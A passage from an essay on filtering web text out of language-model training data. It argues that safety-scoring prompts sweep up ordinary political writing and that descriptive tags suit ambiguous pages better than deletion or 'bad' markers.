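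Existing policies are broader than their purpose requires. In the scoring prompt from Maini and colleagues, a "brief, indirect" mention of political or religious beliefs is enough for a score of 2. A corpus limited to pages with a score of 0 would therefore exclude much ordinary political writing, and the rewriting step would turn that writing into material for schoolchildren. In the prompt's example of a clearly unsafe text, which has a score of 4, the writer says "we should overthrow the government" because its members are corrupt and don't care about people. Someone living under a dictatorship could write that sentence without endorsing violence. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter would let a malicious developer remove opposition views by changing the trigger phrases.

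Supporters of removal can answer that leaving a page out of a training set doesn't censor it, because the page stays online. Developers already leave out most of the web for more routine reasons. Supporters can also write a narrower policy that covers little besides approval of violence against people. That policy would remove Tom's birthday greeting but keep the solicitor's letter about burglaries.

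This answer is convincing for praise of a killer but weaker for the solicitor's letter and similar text, where deletion would remove sincere complaints about crime along with disguised hostility. A model trained on few such arguments might also be worse at answering them, though no experiment has tested this.

For these pages, a descriptive tag seems better than either deletion or a "bad" marker. A tag on the letter could record that the letter links a hostel to burglaries and proposes nothing. Labellers could agree on that even if they disagreed about the solicitor's motives, and the developer would not have to settle their disagreement before training. A model might well learn from such tags, since Korbak and colleagues found that their markers also reduced the amount of personal data and badly formatted code that models produced. But those markers recorded only whether text met a standard,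 not what it argued.
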